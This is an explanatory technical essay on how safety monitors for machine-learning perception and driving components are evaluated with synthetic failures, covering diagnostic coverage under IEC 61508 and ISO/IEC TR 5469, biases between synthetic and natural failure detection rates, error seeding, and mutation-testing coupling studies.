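# Whether mutated, corrupted and synthetic failures represent real machine-learning failures

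## Why safety monitors are tested on synthetic failures

A safety monitor checks a machine-learning component while it runs and rejects or overrides outputs it classes as unsafe. Engineers measure a monitor by its diagnostic coverage, the share of the component's dangerous failures that it detects, weighted by how often each failure occurs. A good neural network's dangerous failures are rare, and nobody can list them in advance, so developers create failures on purpose. They alter the network, corrupt its input images, simulate bad weather or search for scenes that the network gets wrong, then count how many of the resulting failures the monitor flags. How far this count applies to a system in service depends on how closely the manufactured failures resemble those that occur on their own.

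A car might use a neural network to detect pedestrians in images from its front camera, then plan its path from the network's output. A monitor running alongside can apply the brakes when that output looks unreliable. A similar car is a worked example in TR 5469, a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC on AI and functional safety (the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly). The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). In the example, a "mission layer" perceives the road, plans and steers, while a "protection layer" identifies the conditions for a protective stop.

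According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), traditional monitors check a system's decisions and often assume its perception is correct. An industrial robot, for instance, can compare its braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. No rule that simple can determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, so a monitor for a neural network that processes camera images has to rely on indirect signs of error in the image, the network's internal activity or its output.

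### Fault, error and failure

IEC 61508, the basic international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can impair a unit's ability to perform its function. It defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure occurs when the unit stops performing the required function or does not perform it as required.

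Suppose a memory cell in the car's processor sticks at zero. The stuck cell is the fault, and the wrong number the processor reads from it is an error. If the network then reports an empty road where a person is walking, the pedestrian detector has failed. The failure is dangerous if the car would drive on towards the person. A false report of a pedestrian is usually a safe failure, because it only causes needless braking.

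A trained network can also fail when its hardware works perfectly. The fault may then be a gap in the training data, such as too few images of people in wheelchairs. Safety engineers call this a systematic failure, meaning that it follows deterministically from its cause and that only a change of design or procedure can remove it. Given the same image and weights, the network will normally miss the same pedestrian every time. Machine-learning researchers call any wrong output of a network an "error", but a safety engineer would class it as a failure of the component.

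### Diagnostic coverage

Let λDD be the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect, and λDU the rate of dangerous failures that they leave undetected. Diagnostic coverage is then

DC = λDD / (λDD + λDU)

The terms are rates, in failures per hour, so parts that fail more often count for more. Suppose the circuit board under the network has three parts that can fail dangerously: a memory chip at 50 failures per billion hours, a power supply at 30 and a clock at 20. If self-tests catch 99 percent of the memory failures, 90 percent of the power failures and 60 percent of the clock failures, coverage is (49.5 + 27 + 12) / 100, or 88.5 percent. If the memory and the clock swapped failure rates, coverage would drop to 76.8 percent, even though the self-tests would still catch the same percentage of each part's failures.

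IEC 61508 limits the share of dangerous failures that a designer may claim a diagnostic technique detects. The limit is 60 percent for a technique of low effectiveness, 90 percent for medium and 99 percent for high. The table applies these limits to a network that fails dangerously once per 1,000 hours of driving, a rate invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Band | Coverage | Undetected, out of 1,000 dangerous failures | Average time between undetected failures |
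|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 400 | 2,500 hours |
| Medium | 90% | 100 | 10,000 hours |
| High | 99% | 10 | 100,000 hours |

An undetected failure does not necessarily end in a collision, because a radar or the driver may still intervene. Detection only helps if the alarm comes while the car can still stop. A monitor could also reach a 100 percent detection rate by braking all the time, so the detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

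### Why the measure suits hardware better than networks

Engineers use diagnostic coverage to analyze random hardware failures, which wear, heat or radiation cause at unpredictable times. An engineer starts from the parts list and lists how each part can fail. For example, a resistor can go open or short, and a memory bit can stick. Failure rates come from handbooks and field returns. The engineer then decides which failure modes are dangerous and determines which of those the diagnostics catch, if necessary by injecting the fault into a prototype.

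This procedure relies on a fault model, which TR 5469 defines as a simplifying abstraction of the real effects likely to cause errors. Different physical causes often produce similar errors, so a few failure modes can represent many causes. An injected short circuit is as artificial as a digitally blurred photograph, but engineers know roughly how often resistors short. The approach still works for the chip that runs the network, where engineers can change individual weights to imitate memory faults.

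The network's learned behaviour cannot be broken down into a list of parts. Its weights do not wear out, and the same weights can detect one pedestrian and miss the next. The failure rate depends on both the network and its surroundings, so it differs between a rainy city and an empty motorway. Failure modes cannot be derived from a written specification either, because the training data take its place. For the example car, the first question in TR 5469 is how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image. The report's clause on fault models lists the data sets, the model and the learning process as relevant to machine learning, but gives no failure modes or rates for them. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), the safety engineer Peter Ladkin writes that the techniques of IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software whose internal workings are hard to analyse, and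 that statistical alternatives remain controversial for safety-related software.

Operating data does not readily supply the missing denominator. If the network overlooks a pedestrian and the monitor raises no alarm, the car's log shows an empty road. The dangerous undetected failures counted in λDU therefore go unrecorded unless someone reviews the footage or compares it with data from another sensor.

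Even with such a review, collecting enough failures takes a long time. A monitor with true coverage c has probability cⁿ of catching all of n independent dangerous failures from operation. To demonstrate 99 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence, a developer needs 0.99ⁿ to fall below 0.05, which takes 299 failures without a miss. At one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours, that is about 299,000 hours of driving, or 34 years for one car running day and night. If the network is ten times as reliable, collecting the failures takes ten times as long. Retraining the network puts the earlier record in doubt, because training data added to fix one weakness can affect measures against other risks.

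### The position of the standards

TR 5469 is non-mandatory guidance, although Ladkin notes that courts and other organisations use such documents as a guide to how the profession views its practice. Its clause on monitors describes a supervisory component that detects potentially unsafe output, after which the system moves to or stays in a safe state. The monitor may also use machine learning, in which case its independence from the main network needs consideration. The network's confidence score is useful as an alarm but risky, because classifiers often assign high confidence to wrong outputs.

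For verification, the ISO and IEC working groups encourage simulation and fault injection, partly because some scenes are too dangerous or too expensive to stage on a road. They also ask for evidence of realism, such as a correlation between simulated and real results. They acknowledge that any statistical bound on a network's error rate relies on test data "sufficiently similar" to the data in production. Yet the same clause allows developers to over-represent improbable, high-impact events in proportion to risk. That makes sense for finding hazards, but a detection rate from such a test set does not weight failures by how often they occur, as diagnostic coverage requires.

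ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts. Part 1, which the German standards body DIN lists under the title *Artificial intelligence*, will contain requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. Part 2, a proposed guidance document also titled *Artificial intelligence*, covers the same topics without requirements. Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, gives examples of application. Its comment period as a committee draft ended on 11 April 2026, and another ballot remains before publication. The British standards body BSI lists ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) as current.

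Carmakers may face numerical targets. In September 2026 the Chinese broadcaster CRI reported, in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), that China's standards administration had approved a project for an international standard on AI safety in cars, under joint Chinese and American leadership. Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, gave a ceiling of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving, which developers must divide among AI subsystems and scenarios. With the network assumed in the table above, a monitor with exactly 90 percent coverage would miss enough failures to use up the whole allowance. This holds only if the 90 percent refers to failures on the road.

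### Natural failures and their stand-ins

A natural failure is an error that a network makes on an input that arose in operation and was not designed to make it fail. In a well-known case, an experimental Uber vehicle struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. By Ladkin's account, the sensors registered her, but the system kept changing and resetting its classification of her during the five seconds before the collision. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking system, and its own system braked only a fraction of a second before impact. Because the failure unfolded over time, a test set of single photographs could not reproduce it.

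Many monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the network's training data, rather than looking for wrong outputs directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the makers designed the car for, while a rare European sign is within them, but the network may not have learned it from the few training images that show it. Blurred cameras, or fog thicker than the designers anticipated, also make the input unlike the training data.

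A network may detect a pedestrian in unfamiliar fog but miss one on a clear day, in a street much like those in its training data. Because unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to wrong output, and familiar input sometimes does, Ferreira and colleagues argue for judging monitors by the wrong predictions they catch. The best image classifier in their survey scored close to 91 percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so it got roughly one image in eleven wrong even though the test images were the same kind as its training images. They add that a monitor's success may vary with the kind of threat, and that tests should include every threat the safety analysis identifies.

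Safety engineers can thus sort natural failures into types that share a cause, such as sensor degradation, unfamiliar objects or errors on ordinary-looking inputs. These types replace the memory chip, power supply and clock in the earlier sum, but engineers lack reliable rates for them. If a test set's mixture of types differs from that of natural failures, its detection rate may be higher or lower than the real coverage.

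A held-out test set, the labelled images that developers keep back from training, is the closest thing to a ready supply of natural failures. Cameras recorded these images in real streets, and nobody designed them to defeat the network. However, they usually come from the same recording campaign as the training images, and so from the same cities, seasons and cameras. Hodge and colleagues point out that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect, which leaves gaps where a monitor may matter most. The share of night scenes, for example, also depends on how many the collectors recorded.

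A misclassified test image may not represent a dangerous failure. The network may have missed a person standing far from the road, or it may detect the same person a tenth of a second later. In some cases the network is correct because a person mislabeled the image. The remaining errors are useful evidence of how networks fail on ordinary-looking inputs, but they are often few, and they reveal little about failures caused by conditions such as a dirty lens or an overturned truck.

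Developers enlarge the supply in four ways:

- Mutation intervenes in the weights or the training, producing an altered copy of the network that fails on ordinary images, a practice borrowed from software testing together with its assumption that tests which detect simple faults also detect most complex ones (the coupling effect).
- Corruption intervenes in the image, adding noise, blur or artificial fog to a photograph whose correct label stays the same.
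- Simulation intervenes in the scene, where a program places pedestrians, vehicles, light and weather before it renders the camera's view.
- Edge-case generation intervenes in the choice of input, with an algorithm that searches through possible images or scenes for those on which the network fails.

A mutant can fail on real photographs, but it is not the network that will run in the car. Corruption, simulation and edge-case generation leave the network unchanged but feed it inputs that no car recorded in service.

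## How a detection rate on synthetic failures can differ from real coverage

Synthetic failures can represent natural ones by looking like them, by producing the same ranking of competing monitors, or by being detected at the same rate. A developer who quotes a detection rate on synthetic failures as diagnostic coverage assumes that the monitor detects natural failures at the same rate. Neither a realistic appearance nor a reliable ranking guarantees this.

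### Appearance, ranking and detection rate

*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) defines four ways in which a synthetic image can match a real image of the same scene. They can have similar pixels, produce similar activity inside the network, or produce similar outputs. The fourth, safety-aware fidelity, only requires the network to make the same safety-relevant mistakes on both images. A simulator that draws a pedestrian badly at 200 metres can still meet this requirement if the car is moving slowly, because the car does not yet need to detect that person.

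Two images with similar pixels can produce different outputs from a network, even when a person cannot see the difference between the images. The outputs are guaranteed to be similar if the images differ by no more than the network's robustness bound, the largest change that leaves its output nearly the same.

Identical outputs can have different causes. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that steers 20 degrees to the left in both the real and the simulated version of a scene, but reacts to a pedestrian in the real image and to a road sign in the simulated one. The study tested three driving networks on 2,126 pairs of real street images and simulated copies. It compared the parts of each image that determined the output and found discrepancies that a comparison of outputs alone had missed. If a network misses the same pedestrian in two images for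 different reasons, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity may flag one failure and not the other.

All these definitions apply to single images. In Cheng and colleagues' scheme, a synthetic image passes if at least one real image matches it. A set of faithful images can therefore lack some kinds of natural failure, or contain them in the wrong proportions.

An engineer choosing between two monitors may only need to know which one detects failures better. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) examined whether such a ranking stays the same when the mix of failures changes. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, at three severities, to 1,000 photographs and ran ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the corrupted images. They then compared how well four confidence scores detected the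 classifier's errors, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct one.

When the corruptions were grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, 15 of the 18 comparisons had a winner that led in all four groups. On held-out images, all 15 winners stayed ahead in every possible mix of the groups. When the 15 corruptions were kept separate, 14 comparisons had a winner that led on each corruption. On held-out images, ten of these winners stayed ahead in every mix, three cases remained undecided, and in one the order reversed by at least 0.05 for some mix. A reversal is possible because the pooled AUROC also compares errors on foggy images with correct outputs on noisy ones, and a winner can lead within each corruption but do worse on those pairs.

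The analysis changes only the proportions of the corruptions, so it does not cover the possibility that natural fog affects the scores differently from artificial fog. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, reject the general rule that rankings carry over from injected faults to real ones. Each software product has its own real faults, and the best product may do worst on the faults that a tester adds. Even a correct ranking does not establish the detection rate on natural failures. For example, two monitors could detect 94 and 90 percent of synthetic failures but only 67 and 60 percent of natural ones.

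*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) recommends sampling both the injected faults and the computer's workload from those expected in operation, to minimize bias in the measured detection rate. Popov and Strigini describe a case close to this ideal, in which a laboratory exposes a computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in service, but of the same types and with the same spatial distribution. Faults then occur more often, but there is no reason to expect the proportion that can be detected to change, unless a second fault arrives before the computer has dealt with the first. Popov and Strigini put software design faults at the other extreme, because there the chance of detecting an injected fault may be unrelated to the chance of detecting a real one.

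### The two sources of bias

Suppose an engineer sorts failures into types, numbered by i. Let qᵢ be the share of type i in the synthetic test set and sᵢ the rate at which the monitor detects synthetic failures of that type. Let pᵢ be the type's share of the dangerous failures in operation and nᵢ the rate at which the monitor detects those natural failures. Then

measured detection rate = Σ qᵢsᵢ

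real coverage = Σ pᵢnᵢ

The quantity Σ pᵢsᵢ is the rate the monitor would reach if the synthetic failures occurred in their natural proportions. Adding it to the difference and subtracting it again gives

Σ qᵢsᵢ − Σ pᵢnᵢ = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)sᵢ + Σ pᵢ(sᵢ − nᵢ)

The first sum on the right is the error from a wrong mix of failure types. It is positive if the test set contains too many failures of the types that the monitor detects easily. The second sum is the gap within types, which is positive if synthetic failures are, on average, easier to detect than natural failures of the same type.

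The following invented figures describe a test set of mostly degraded images for a network that, once deployed, fails mostly on ordinary-looking ones.

| Failure type | Share of test set (q) | Synthetic failures detected (s) | Share in operation (p) | Natural failures detected (n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor degradation | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
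| Ordinary-looking inputs | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

The measured detection rate is 0.686 + 0.180 + 0.070 = 0.936, but real coverage is 0.180 + 0.160 + 0.330 = 0.67. Of the 0.266 difference, 0.14 comes from the test's wrong mix of failure types and 0.126 from the gap between synthetic and real detection rates within types. The monitor misses 33 percent of dangerous failures, about five times the 6.4 percent implied by the test.

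If the network again fails dangerously once per 1,000 hours, the test implies one undetected failure every 15,600 hours, but the true interval is about 3,000 hours. A developer who allows at most one failure per 10,000 hours, the figure Li Bo gave for automated driving, would wrongly conclude that the car met this limit.

With the same figures, a test on synthetic failures can rank two monitors in the wrong order. A second monitor that flags 80 percent of failures of every type, synthetic or natural, would score lower on the test than the first (0.80 against 0.936) but have higher coverage in service (0.80 against 0.67).

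Correcting the proportions removes only the first error. With the natural mix, the synthetic failures in the table would give a detection rate of 0.796, still well above 0.67. No mix of them could bring the rate down to 0.67, because the monitor detects at least 70 percent of every synthetic type. Removing the rest of the bias requires some natural failures of each type.

The bias can also be negative. If developers search for scenes that fool both the network and the monitor, the synthetic failures may be harder to detect than natural ones, in which case the test will understate coverage. When the two sums have opposite signs, they can cancel, so that the overall rates agree even though the rates for individual types differ. That agreement may disappear when the car moves to another city.

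The shares pᵢ are shares of failures, which may not be proportional to the amount of driving. Popov and Strigini warn against weighting the coverage measured in each kind of situation by how often that situation occurs. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of failures by day and 50 percent at night, and 80 percent of driving is by day. Weighting by driving time gives a coverage of 0.82. If the network fails four times as often per hour at night, half of all failures occur then, and coverage is only 0.70. The error can go in either direction, so weighting by driving time does not give a safe lower limit on coverage.

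Researchers use a similar calculation to explain why a model performs worse on new data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the effect of a changed mix of inputs from the effect of changed error rates on the same inputs. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) relates this to the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists have used since 1973 to study income gaps between groups. It splits a gap into a part due to the groups' different characteristics, such as education, and a part due to different incomes among people with the same characteristics.

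How much of the bias is attributed to the wrong mix depends partly on convention. If the difference in shares is multiplied by the natural detection rates instead of the synthetic ones, the total bias in the example is still 0.266, but the wrong mix accounts for 0.175 of it and the gap within types for 0.091.

The comparison also depends on how the engineer divides failures into types. Suppose the ordinary-looking inputs in the table include both fully visible and partly hidden pedestrians, and the monitor detects 80 percent of the network's failures on the first group and 40 percent on the second. If three quarters of the synthetic failures but only three eighths of the natural ones involve fully visible pedestrians, the rates are 0.70 and 0.55, as in the table. The whole gap within this type would then come from the synthetic failures having the wrong mix of two subtypes that the engineer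 had not separated.

A test set may lack a natural failure type, such as overturned trucks, so there is no synthetic detection rate to compare with the natural one. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* handles a similar difficulty by comparing error rates only on inputs that occur in both sets of data. A small average difference can also hide a large one in a small group. For example, a monitor could have high coverage overall and still miss most failures that involve people in wheelchairs. For this reason, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) adds tests for subgroups to the standard two-part split.

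### Error seeding

Software engineers faced a related problem in the 1970s in estimating how many errors remained in a program. Harlan Mills proposed error seeding, which resembles how biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some of them. An engineer plants known errors in the program and gives it to a tester who does not know which errors are planted. The engineer then assumes that the tester has found the same share of the planted errors as of the native errors, which programmers made by accident.

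Suppose the tester finds 95 of 100 planted errors and 57 native ones. If the tester also finds 95 percent of native errors, the program had 57 / 0.95 = 60 of them, and three remain. But if the tester finds only 60 percent of native errors, the program had 57 / 0.60 = 95, and 38 remain. A developer who divided a monitor's correct alarms in service by its detection rate on synthetic failures would make the same mistake, and with these numbers would estimate three missed failures when there were 38.

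*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits Mills with the idea and analyses its statistics. The simplest model assumes all errors are equally easy to find. In an example based on the report's figures, a program contains 80 native and 20 planted errors, and the tester finds 25 errors. If five of these are planted, the method correctly estimates 80 native errors. If six are planted, the estimate is 63, and if four are planted, it is 105.

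Planting more errors reduces this scatter, but if native errors are inherently harder to find than planted ones, the estimate will be too low however many the engineer plants. The report therefore also considers models that sort errors by difficulty. One of them requires the engineer to know what share of the program's errors falls in each category, much as the bias formula requires the natural shares pᵢ.

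Later experiments suggest that planted faults are often too easy to detect. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* describes more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems. The systems' regression tests, which developers run after each change, consistently detected up to 72 percent of the injected faults. Those faults did not represent the ones that remain in finished software, which have already escaped such tests.

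*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, applies the same reasoning to mutants, which are copies of a program with one small change each. The share of mutants that a set of tests detects is a meaningful estimate only if mutants reflect how often actual faults occur, an assumption the chapter calls implausible. It recommends aiming to detect every mutant in the sample, so that the result does not depend on their proportions. It still says that a seeding estimate of the number of remaining faults, with its known weaknesses, is better than a guess.

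### How coverage depends on the monitored network

A coverage figure can become wrong even if the monitor and the roads stay the same. Popov and Strigini argue that coverage cannot be defined for a monitor alone, because the component it watches determines which failures reach it. In principle, a change in the component's faults or operating conditions can move coverage to any value between 0 and 1, although they consider the extremes unlikely. For example, a developer could fix a fault whose failures the monitor always caught and accidentally introduce one whose failures the monitor always misses.

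In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether training could have such an effect. They trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and saved it at five stages of training. They paired each version with the same monitor, which contained no machine learning. The monitor tracked obstacles with a simulated laser scanner and braked if the car came too close to one.

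The researchers planned a trip from each of 150 starting points and ran each trip with every combination of four traffic levels and four random seeds, which made 2,400 scenarios. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each version of the driver first ran every scenario without the monitor until it reached its destination or crashed.

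They then replayed each run exactly, with the monitor switched on but able to brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, because earlier braking, for instance after a false alarm, might have kept the car from ever reaching the dangerous situation. They calculated coverage by dividing the number of crashes the monitor averted by the number that occurred without it, so an alarm that came too late to prevent the crash did not count. The table gives the results for default traffic.

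| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Between the second and fifth stages, the driver's own crash rate fell by 42 percent, and coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57. The rate of crashes that the monitor averted, which is the product of the first two columns of results, dropped from 0.38 to about 0.17 per kilometre. The rate of crashes it failed to avert rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125. On balance, the extra training removed only crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. Better driving did not always reduce coverage, since both improved between the third and fourth stages.

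With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version of the driver crashed 26 percent less often than the second when both ran without the monitor, but 18 percent more often when both ran with it.

Terrosi and colleagues also calculated what would happen if an engineer measured coverage at the second stage and reused the figure at the fifth. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the engineer would predict 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39 percent below the simulated car's rate of 0.174.

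Tests on mutated networks may have a similar problem. A mutant may fail in obvious ways that a monitor catches easily, while the finished network fails mainly in situations it did not learn to handle in training. The experiment is only indirect evidence, because it compared stages of training and involved no mutants.

Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the effect can occur and do not apply the numbers to real cars. Their driver was immature, and even its fifth version crashed about every 3.5 kilometres in default traffic without the monitor. The replay method also meant that the monitor could not cause accidents, such as by braking hard in front of another vehicle. They suggest repeating the training, and continuing it for longer, to see how often coverage falls. The experiment does not show how common such losses are in practice, but they conclude that developers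 cannot assume the losses will not occur and need to test the network and monitor together after every change to the network.

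## The coupling assumption in software mutation testing

Mutation began as a way to measure how thoroughly tests check an ordinary program. A tester plants small faults in the program and counts how many the tests catch, assuming that tests sensitive enough to catch small faults will also catch the larger ones programmers make. Researchers have examined this assumption for several decades, with mostly encouraging results for software. Applying it to a safety monitor requires further assumptions that those researchers did not test.

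### How mutation testing works

The following function decides whether a car has to brake, given the distance to an obstacle and the distance the car needs to stop, both in metres:

```
def must_brake(distance, stopping_distance):
    return distance <= stopping_distance
```

A mutation operator is a rule for changing code, such as replacing one comparison sign with another. Replacing the `<=` in the function gives five mutants, one each for `<`, `>`, `>=`, `==` and `!=`. Other common operators change a constant, negate a condition or delete a statement.

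Suppose the developer writes two tests for a car that needs 20 metres to stop. The function should return false for an obstacle 50 metres away and true for one 10 metres away. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The first test kills the mutants with `>`, `>=` and `!=`, which all return true at 50 metres. The second kills the one with `==`, which returns false at 10 metres. The mutant with `<` survives because it differs from the original only when the two distances are equal. The mutation score, the share of mutants that the tests kill, is four out of five, or 80 percent. Adding a test with the obstacle at exactly 20 metres raises the score to 100 percent.

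An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can kill it. For instance, a loop that counts up from zero in steps of one ends at the same point whether its condition is `i < 10` or `i != 10`. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so testers have to inspect the surviving mutants or accept a mutation score that is somewhat too low.

### The two hypotheses

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, observed that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect and proposed using it to reduce testing work. Their article is also the usual citation for the competent programmer hypothesis, the idea that competent programmers write programs that are close to correct. The blog post *Mutation testing its days in the limelight are over* (2021) points out that the article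 mentions the term but is about choosing test data. The article doesn't show that small random changes resemble programmers' mistakes.

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues formalized both hypotheses in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (1980). Let P be the program under test and f the function it should compute. Let Φ be the set of programs close to P, and let μ be a small subset of Φ, the mutants. The competent programmer hypothesis is that either P or some program in Φ computes f. The coupling effect is that tests that distinguish P from every non-equivalent program in μ also distinguish it from every non-equivalent program in Φ.

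Together, the hypotheses would let a tester prove a program correct. Suppose P passes a set of tests that kills all its non-equivalent mutants. By the coupling effect, these tests also distinguish P from every nearby program that behaves differently. If P were wrong, one of those nearby programs would be correct, and P would fail at least one test by giving a different answer from it. Since P passes every test, it must be correct.

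Budd and colleagues treated coupling as an open question and proved that it holds for some restricted classes of programs. One such class is decision tables, which list combinations of yes-or-no conditions and the actions to take for each. If every rule in a table leads to a different set of actions, tests that kill all the mutants with one altered entry also rule out every other table with the same conditions and actions.

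Without that restriction, coupling can fail badly. In their counterexample, one program acts when the first and third of four conditions have the same answer, while another acts when the second and fourth do. Eight tests kill every mutant of the first program, yet both programs give the same results on all eight. They disagree on the other eight possible inputs. A developer who wrote the first program when the second was needed could therefore get a perfect mutation score even though the program is wrong on half of all possible inputs.

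Early experiments supported the coupling effect, but they used only artificial faults. According to a reader's notes on *Hints on Test Data Selection*, tests for some Fortran programs killed more than 22,000 mutants that each contained several changes. In 1992 Offutt reported further experiments on complex faults made by combining simple ones, and all of them supported the effect. However, two mistyped operators in one program may not resemble a misunderstood requirement. The description of Mälardalen University's research project *EXACT Experimental Analysis of the Coupling Effect Hypothesis in Software Testing* similarly criticises studies of the effect because nearly all had used small programs and faults generated for the experiment.

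### Coupling between mutants and real faults

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined faults that programmers had made by accident. The researchers searched the records of five open-source Java programs, isolated 357 faults that developers had found and fixed, and generated 230,000 mutants of the corrected code. For each fault, they compared two sets of the developers' tests, identical except that one contained a new or strengthened test that exposed the fault. They counted the fault as coupled if this test also killed at least one mutant that the other set had missed. Seventy-three percent of the faults met this criterion.

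A new test may kill more mutants simply because it runs code that no earlier test reached. Just and colleagues therefore separated the 222 comparisons in which the new test ran additional statements from the 258 in which it did not. The new test killed 28 more mutants on average in the first group but only two more in the second, where 40 percent of the new tests killed no additional mutants.

The researchers then examined the 95 uncoupled faults by hand. Stronger versions of existing operators could have imitated 25 of them, such as calls with two arguments in the wrong order, and new operators could have imitated seven. They found no suitable operator for the other 63, which make up 17 percent of all the faults. In 37 of these, the developers had used a wrong algorithm and had to modify or replace it. Another seven involved surplus code that the developers had to delete. Four were numerical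 errors. One of these checked whether either of two numbers was zero by testing whether `u * v` equals zero, but the product of two large nonzero integers can overflow to exactly zero.

The study could only include faults that developers had noticed, fixed and covered with a test. It began with 1,179 candidate fixes and excluded many because the old code did not compile or no test reproduced the fault. The study therefore cannot show whether mutants represent faults that still escape testing.

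In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) did a similar analysis of 1,502 bugs that Google developers had marked as high priority. For 1,043 of them, about 70 percent, the test added with the fix killed at least one mutant that had survived the earlier tests. If the developers had seen that mutant earlier and written a test for it, they might have prevented the bug.

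The researchers also examined 50 of the uncoupled bugs. They judged that stronger or additional operators might have imitated 27 of them, but found no obvious operator for the other 23, which included subtle configuration errors. Petrović and colleagues conclude that mutation testing helps check whether programmers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right algorithm. In the braking example, tests can kill all five mutants even if the developer forgot about the distance the car travels before its brakes respond.

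In *Re-visiting the coupling between mutants and real faults*, Laurent, Gaffney and Ventresque (2022) used newer versions of the Java fault collection and two mutation tools. They found that 80.7 percent of 337 faults were coupled to at least one mutant. Most of these faults were coupled to mutants from both tools, so the result does not depend on one tool.

A stricter criterion gives a lower figure. Gay and Salahirad (2023), in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, called a mutant strongly coupled only if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault, and for the same reasons. They applied 31 operators to the lines developers had changed to fix 144 faults, producing 32,002 mutants. Just over half of the faults, 74, had a strongly coupled mutant. In the Closure compiler, one of the five programs, only six of 22 faults did, because its extensive validity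 checks caught many of the mutants and made additional tests fail.

### Realistic-looking mutants

Several research groups have tried to improve mutants by making them look more like real faults. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing*, examined whether this makes them behave more like real faults. Their study covered 592 faults in 15 Java projects and used four tools:

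- PiTest makes simple changes according to fixed rules.
- IBIR reverses patterns that developers have used to repair real faults.
- DeepMutation uses a neural network trained on about 787,000 code changes that fixed bugs.
- µBERT hides one element of the code and has a pre-trained language model called CodeBERT suggest replacements. In `mid = (low + high) / 2`, for example, it may replace `low` with `high`.

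The researchers measured textual similarity with a score that developers of machine translation use to compare sentences. For similarity in behaviour they used the Ochiai coefficient. If A is the set of tests that fail on the real fault and B the set that fail on the mutant, the coefficient is

|A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|)

If tests 1 and 2 expose the real fault and tests 2 and 3 kill the mutant, only test 2 detects both, so the coefficient is 1 / √(2 × 2), or 0.5. It reaches 1 only if exactly the same tests detect the fault and the mutant.

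Textual similarity barely predicted similarity in behaviour, with correlations below 0.1. The average coefficient was 0.42 for the mutants that looked most like the real fault, 0.40 for those that looked least like it and 0.41 for mutants chosen at random. IBIR produced at least one mutant with the same failing tests for 76 percent of the faults, PiTest for 65 percent, µBERT for 61 percent and DeepMutation for 10 percent. DeepMutation was at a disadvantage because it made only ten mutants per method, but its mutants were also easier to kill. When µBERT and PiTest produced equal numbers of mutants, µBERT's language model matched about as many real faults as PiTest's fixed rules.

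Because the studies used different criteria, their headline figures are not directly comparable:

| Study | Real faults | Faults with a matching mutant | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just and colleagues | 357 | 73% | The test that exposes the fault kills an additional mutant |
| Petrović and colleagues | 1,502 | 70% | A surviving mutant dies when developers add the test for the fault |
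| Laurent and colleagues | 337 | 80.7% | A mutant from either of two tools is coupled to the fault |
| Ojdanic and colleagues | 592 | 70.5% | A mutant from any of four tools makes exactly the same tests fail |
| Gay and Salahirad | 144 | 51% | A mutant makes exactly the same tests fail for the same reasons |

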